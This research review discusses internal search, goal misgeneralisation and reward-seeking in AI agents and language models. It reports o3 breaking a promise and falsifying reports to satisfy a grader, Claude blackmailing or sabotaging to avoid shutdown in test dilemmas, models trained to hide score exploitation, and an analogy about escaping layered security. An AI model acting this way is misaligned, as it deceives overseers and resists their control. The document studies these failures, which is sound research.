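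Suppose, for illustration, that a model has a 95% chance of exploring the branch it needs at each choice and never returns to one it missed. It would solve 77% of problems with five choices, 36% of those with 20, and fewer than 1% of those with 100. A model that noticed missed branches and went back to them would do much better, so how much they matter depends on how well the model checks its work.

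Unsystematic search limits what a model can achieve, but the model is still searching rather than giving fixed responses. The volunteers studied by Huys and colleagues also left gaps in their searches.

### Whether search in text is internal

The 2019 definition requires the search to take place inside the system, so whether written reasoning counts depends on what the system includes. Written reasoning is only output if the system is a network during a single forward pass, but the search happens inside the system if that means the model as it normally runs, rereading what it has written. We normally say that a person who solves a problem on paper has searched for the solution, even though some of the work is on the page.

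The wider boundary fits the original concern better because training has shaped which options the model writes down, how it judges them and when it stops, while the surrounding software only feeds each token back as input. Gandhi and colleagues distinguish this from external search, in which a separate procedure collects many answers from a model and selects among them. People usually write that procedure, as they wrote the tree search in chess engines, so it is not an example of training producing a search.

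Written search is less worrying than hidden search if people can tell from the text what the model is trying to achieve. But the text may not describe the computation accurately. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, and it described the usual school method of carrying the one. Inside the network, one group of features had estimated the sum while another had computed its last digit, 5.

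That text was an explanation after the fact, and the model had not needed it to get the answer. On parity, however, models answered at close to chance unless they wrote out the count. When a model depends on its written steps, the text must carry some of the computation. But the network still chooses in its hidden activity which options to write down, so a reader could see a fair comparison of three plans without learning why the model never proposed a fourth.

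### Whether long tasks require search

As of late 2026, agents built on language models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They seem to be the kind of agent the argument's first premise describes, since no set of ready-made responses could cover every obstacle in a day's work. They typically write out their reasoning, change some code, run tests and try again when a test fails.

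But an agent can work out a response without comparing alternatives. An agent that reads an error message and corrects the line listed there is using control, in Demski's sense, while one that tries two corrections and keeps whichever passes more tests is searching. A finished program does not show how much of each the agent used, and a long task leaves room for a lot of both.

The experiments with written reasoning suggest why search is easy to confuse with computation that simply takes many steps. Writing helps a model with Parity because the task needs more successive steps than one forward pass allows, even though counting doesn't require comparing options. In Countdown, the model uses writing to try combinations and reject them. So when an agent needs to write at length, that is evidence that it needs many steps, but only sometimes evidence that it needs search.

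A better test would stop an agent from proposing alternatives or backtracking but allow it just as much reasoning of other kinds. The meaningless padding in the Countdown experiment was a crude version of this test. If agents restricted in this way failed at most day-long tasks, that would support the premise that such work requires a search somewhere in the system. The search could happen in the text or through repeatedly running tests, so this result would not show that the network also searches within a forward pass.

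## Experiments on goals that go astray without internal search

Alignment researchers worry about internal search mainly because it could help a system pursue the wrong goal competently, but a system might do that without searching. Goal misgeneralisation happens when a trained system keeps its skill in new situations but pursues something its trainers did not intend. If simple rules can cause this, proving that a network does not search would not prove that it is safe.

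### Two agents that follow simple rules

Barnett invented two examples of such rules. In *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?*, he imagined an agent in a maze that earns a reward for each chest it opens and needs a key for each one. If keys are scarce in training, collecting them is a good way to earn reward. Training could then produce a network that moves along the wall until it sees a key and then heads for the key. The network compares options only at the very end, when it picks the move with the highest score, but an observer might think it was comparing routes to get as many keys as possible. In a maze with more keys than chests, the agent would go on collecting keys it had no use for.

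Wei Dai asked for a realistic case of harm from a system that does no search, and Barnett responded with a lunar lander. The lander earns a reward for touching down on a landing pad. Two flags mark each pad, but in training every pad is also red, and the network learns to steer by the colour:

- If the red ground is to the left, it runs the left thruster at 45% and the right one at 50%.
- If the red ground is to the right, it does the reverse.
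- If the red ground is directly below, it runs both at 35%.

When the pad is blue and a crater is red, the lander steers skilfully into the crater. Better vision would not prevent this, because the lander has located the red ground correctly.

Barnett argued that rules of this kind could also govern a much more capable agent, which could call on separate procedures to prove a theorem or find the fastest route to Paris. The route-finding procedure might well use search, but if the agent called it on the wrong occasion, the fault would be in the rule that called it, not in the search.

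### Wrong goals in simple games

Researchers soon produced such failures in real networks. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on video games with computer-generated levels, so that the agents could not succeed by memorising a few levels. In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left, avoids monsters and other obstacles, and earns ten points for reaching a coin. In all 100,000 training levels, the coin was at the right-hand end. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent still avoided the obstacles but usually ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

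Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. A different training method can also help. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the standard way outperformed a comparison policy by only 3.63%, possibly just by avoiding monsters and lava. Another agent, which kept learning in the new levels without any information about reward, learned to go for the coin.

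Langosco and colleagues also built Barnett's maze of keys and chests. They trained an agent with twice as many chests as keys, then tested it with twice as many keys as chests. It went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest. Sometimes it even spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it was carrying. Chasing the pictures fits an agent that heads for anything that looks like a key, rather than one that accurately predicts the results of its moves.

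Another test gives some evidence about what guided the CoinRun agent. The network has one output that chooses moves and another, called the critic, that estimates future reward and helps train the first. The critic's estimates were high near the end of a level whether or not the coin was there. The researchers then made the end wall passable. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the agent ran straight through all 114 times it reached the wall. If it had been choosing moves to reach the states its critic valued most, it would have stopped at the wall or gone back.

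These results favour a simple rule such as "move right", but they do not rule out search. Langosco and colleagues did not look for search inside their networks, and say only that goal misgeneralisation can occur without mesa-optimisation. Their networks had no memory from one move to the next, which makes a long search harder. But Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a Sokoban network that also lacked the repeated computation used by their main agent, and avoiding monsters might involve some look-ahead.

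### A definition that leaves out search

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines the failure broadly enough to apply to any learning system. It occurs when a system's behaviour in a new situation fits some goal other than the intended one, even though the system is still capable of what its designers intended. Here, "capable" means that a little further training or a better prompt would produce the intended behaviour. The definition does not require the system to represent the other goal internally, and the paper states that the failure can occur without explicit search.

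One of their examples is an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. In training, it often had a partner that knew the order, and it learned to follow that partner. The researchers then gave it a partner that always went the wrong way. The agent kept following, even though it could see its reward falling, and did far worse than an agent moving at random. When they instead turned its view upside down, it got stuck. A competent agent with the wrong goal can therefore do more damage than an incompetent one.

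Other experiments by the two groups had similar results:

| Experiment | What the system learned from | What changed | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with cheese (Langosco and colleagues) | Cheese always in the upper right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the upper right corner |
| Maze with a yellow line (Langosco and colleagues) | Reward for reaching the line | A red line and a yellow gem | Chose the gem 89% of the time |
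| Apples, monsters and shields (Shah and colleagues) | Games of 25 steps, with monsters nearly always present | Games of 200 steps, with the monsters often gone early | Kept collecting shields and so missed apples |
| Sums (Shah and colleagues) | Ten worked examples, each with two unknown numbers | No unknown numbers, as in 6 + 2 | Asked "What's 6?" before answering |

The experiment with sums used Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, and gave it the examples in its prompt. In another experiment, an agent earned reward by cutting down trees, which grew back faster when more were left standing. The agent's own skill created the new situation. Once it was good at cutting, it destroyed nearly all the trees and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to cut fewer.

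More varied training often helped. The agent that collected too many shields had trained on 25-step games, and one trained on 100-step games behaved correctly. But the training has to include situations where the intended goal and the substitute call for different behaviour, and 100,000 different CoinRun levels did not do this while the coin stayed at the end. According to the diversity argument, variety also makes internal search more likely. Varying the training could therefore make a wrong goal less likely while also making search more likely.

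Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to show the failure, so the examples provide little evidence about how common it is. The agent that followed its partner is an exception, because they found it in existing research.

### Language models that follow the grader

The substitute goals in these games were things like colours and directions. A language model could learn a much more general goal, which is to do whatever the grader, the automated process that scores its work, seems to reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI measured this tendency in o3. They explain that a model that follows the grader behaves just like one that follows the developers as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, so they had to make the two differ.

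They did so by training copies of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. One copy's documents claimed, for example, that the grader preferred single quotation marks in computer code and OpenAI's leadership preferred double ones. Another copy's documents claimed the opposite. If each copy then used the style it believed the grader preferred, the model was following the grader. Later versions of o3 did this more. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, reports that their responses to disagreements that did not involve the grader changed much less, so they had not simply become more responsive to whatever they read.

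A harder test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then received a task it could complete only with that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Believed the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
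| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version also showed the larger difference in a test where it could falsify reports to a regulator.

A model can follow a grader without search. If it believes the grader likes single quotation marks, it can simply use them. Højmark and colleagues add that a model could cheat out of narrow habit, such as always marking difficult tests to be skipped, without reasoning about reward. But training can also spread a broader tendency. Redwood Research had trained two models that learned to cheat by altering the tests for their code. The difference in coding style between the two beliefs about the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model, but only from 2 to 15 in the other. The invented documents did not mention this kind of cheating, so a habit of altering tests would not explain the change.

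The late version of o3 sometimes compared options in its written reasoning. In one transcript, it considered admitting that it could not finish the task, predicted that the grader would fail that answer, and decided to break its promise. The researchers chose this transcript as an illustration, so it does not show how often the model reasoned this way. The measurements also come from a single training run and mostly from short coding tasks. The researchers needed many attempts to find documents that worked reliably, so a similar test that finds no effect, such as the one on Olmo 3, may have used documents that did not work.

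### How far good behaviour carries over

Goal misgeneralisation concerns bad behaviour that appears unexpectedly in new situations, but good behaviour learned in training can also carry over or fail to. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues tested this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), using fictional dilemmas in which a model could pursue a goal or avoid being shut down by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases, and the researchers tried several kinds of further training.

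| Further training | Approximate amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with more reasoning about ethics | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| A larger set with such reasoning | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | 1% |

Training on examples of the right action alone did little, even though they closely resembled the test. The advice was much less like the test, because the user faced the dilemma and the model only gave an opinion. Yet training on it worked as well as training on 28 times as much text about similar dilemmas. The model trained on the advice also did best in a separate, broader assessment of misbehaviour. In another experiment, training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, together with stories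 of AIs behaving well, cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models given identical training in how to behave can still adopt different values, depending on the documents they were trained on earlier. As in CoinRun, the same training examples can fit more than one goal. But developers can influence which goal a model learns by choosing the earlier documents, without changing those examples.

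The models' written reasoning suggests that comparing options does not cause their misbehaviour. Before the training on advice, one model reasoned that a shutdown would stop it serving its goal, and that the best way to prevent the shutdown was to use an engineer's affair against him. After the training, a model listed five options, including blackmail, and chose to comply with the shutdown. It searched more openly than before but judged the options differently. These are selected excerpts. The models also got their goals from the prompt, so the dilemmas test what a model will do to achieve its goal more than whether training gave it the wrong one. Kutasov and colleagues also say they do not fully understand why some of their methods work.

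### Whether the danger needs search

Shah, who took part in the discussion below *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?*, distinguished three things that people might worry about:

- An AI could behave harmfully in new situations in any way at all.
- It could behave as if it had a goal, and this goal could differ from the one it was trained for.
- It could contain an explicit search, with an explicit world model and an explicit objective.

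He thought most readers of the 2019 paper worried about explicit search, and he wanted them to worry instead about goal-directed behaviour, whatever produces it. Any proposed safeguard should then also work on the CoinRun agent, whether or not it searches.

Vladimir Mikulik, who co-wrote the 2019 paper and was happy to drop the claim that agents are optimisers, broadly agreed. He thought the claim he kept, that agents' goals generally differ from the reward, made sense on almost any view of what goals are, even Dennett's. But he did not want to talk only about harmful behaviour, because he expected solutions to come from a definite theory of how agents are built. Barnett answered that a wrong theory could lead researchers to search a network for an objective that is not there.

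Hubinger was uncertain, but he thought that all the models he worried about most would search internally at least as much as people do. He accepted that simple agents could go wrong in the ways Barnett described, but doubted that an agent could be capable enough in new situations to pose a serious risk without optimising.

Byrnes, a commenter, compared three prisoners. Alice plots her escape all day, Bob plots for an hour a day, and Carol never plots, though she would walk out if she found a door open. The prison has five layers of security, and each works 90% of the time. If the layers fail independently, all five fail together only once in 100,000 times, so Carol will almost certainly stay inside. Bob looks for a plan that defeats all five at once, which makes him nearly as dangerous as Alice, even though he spends 96% of his time like Carol. Byrnes therefore asks whether any real part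 of a system's behaviour is a deliberate search for ways to reach the wrong goal.

The game experiments support Shah and Mikulik, since they showed agents competently pursuing wrong goals without anyone having to find a search process inside them. The experiments do not refute Hubinger, because an agent that runs past a coin does not pose a serious risk. Byrnes's example suggests that both sides could be right, because a system can have a wrong goal without searching, but search makes it much harder to contain.

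### What depends on the answer

Hubinger hoped that if dangerous systems do search, researchers could separate a network into parts and examine its objective. Wentworth hoped they could also replace the objective. Neither would be straightforward in a network like Barnett's lander, which has rules about red ground but no separate objective. Hubinger replied that a short list of rules is easy to read. He was more concerned about agents whose own optimising changes their goals, as seems to happen in people.

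The CoinRun critic shows that a partial reading of a network can mislead. Someone who took the critic's estimates for the agent's objective would have wrongly predicted that the agent would stop at the wall. Researchers can practise on models whose objectives they already know. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) describe an exercise in which four teams investigated a model trained to exploit flaws in how AI systems are scored and to hide that it was doing so. They also released a similar model for others to practise on. Højmark and colleagues avoided the problem of partial readings by changing what a model believed and watching its behaviour, which can reveal what the behaviour depends on even if the network has no separate objective to find.

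Whether a misdirected system searches internally also affects how well it would cope with obstacles. Painting the crater grey would defeat the red-seeking lander. Shah and colleagues imagine a far more capable programming assistant whose goal is to get people to click the "merge" button that accepts its work. It writes useful code at first, but later works out that it could hack into other computers, steal money and bribe people to click. A search for ways to get more clicks could find these tactics, but fixed rules learned from writing code would be unlikely to include them.

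Researchers could test whether an agent searches internally or only follows rules by training it until it reliably pursued a wrong goal, then blocking every method it had used in training while leaving an unfamiliar one open. An agent that only followed rules would usually fail, unless one of its rules happened to suit the new method. An agent that could search would be more likely to find the new method, and changing its internal predictions should then change the method it chose.
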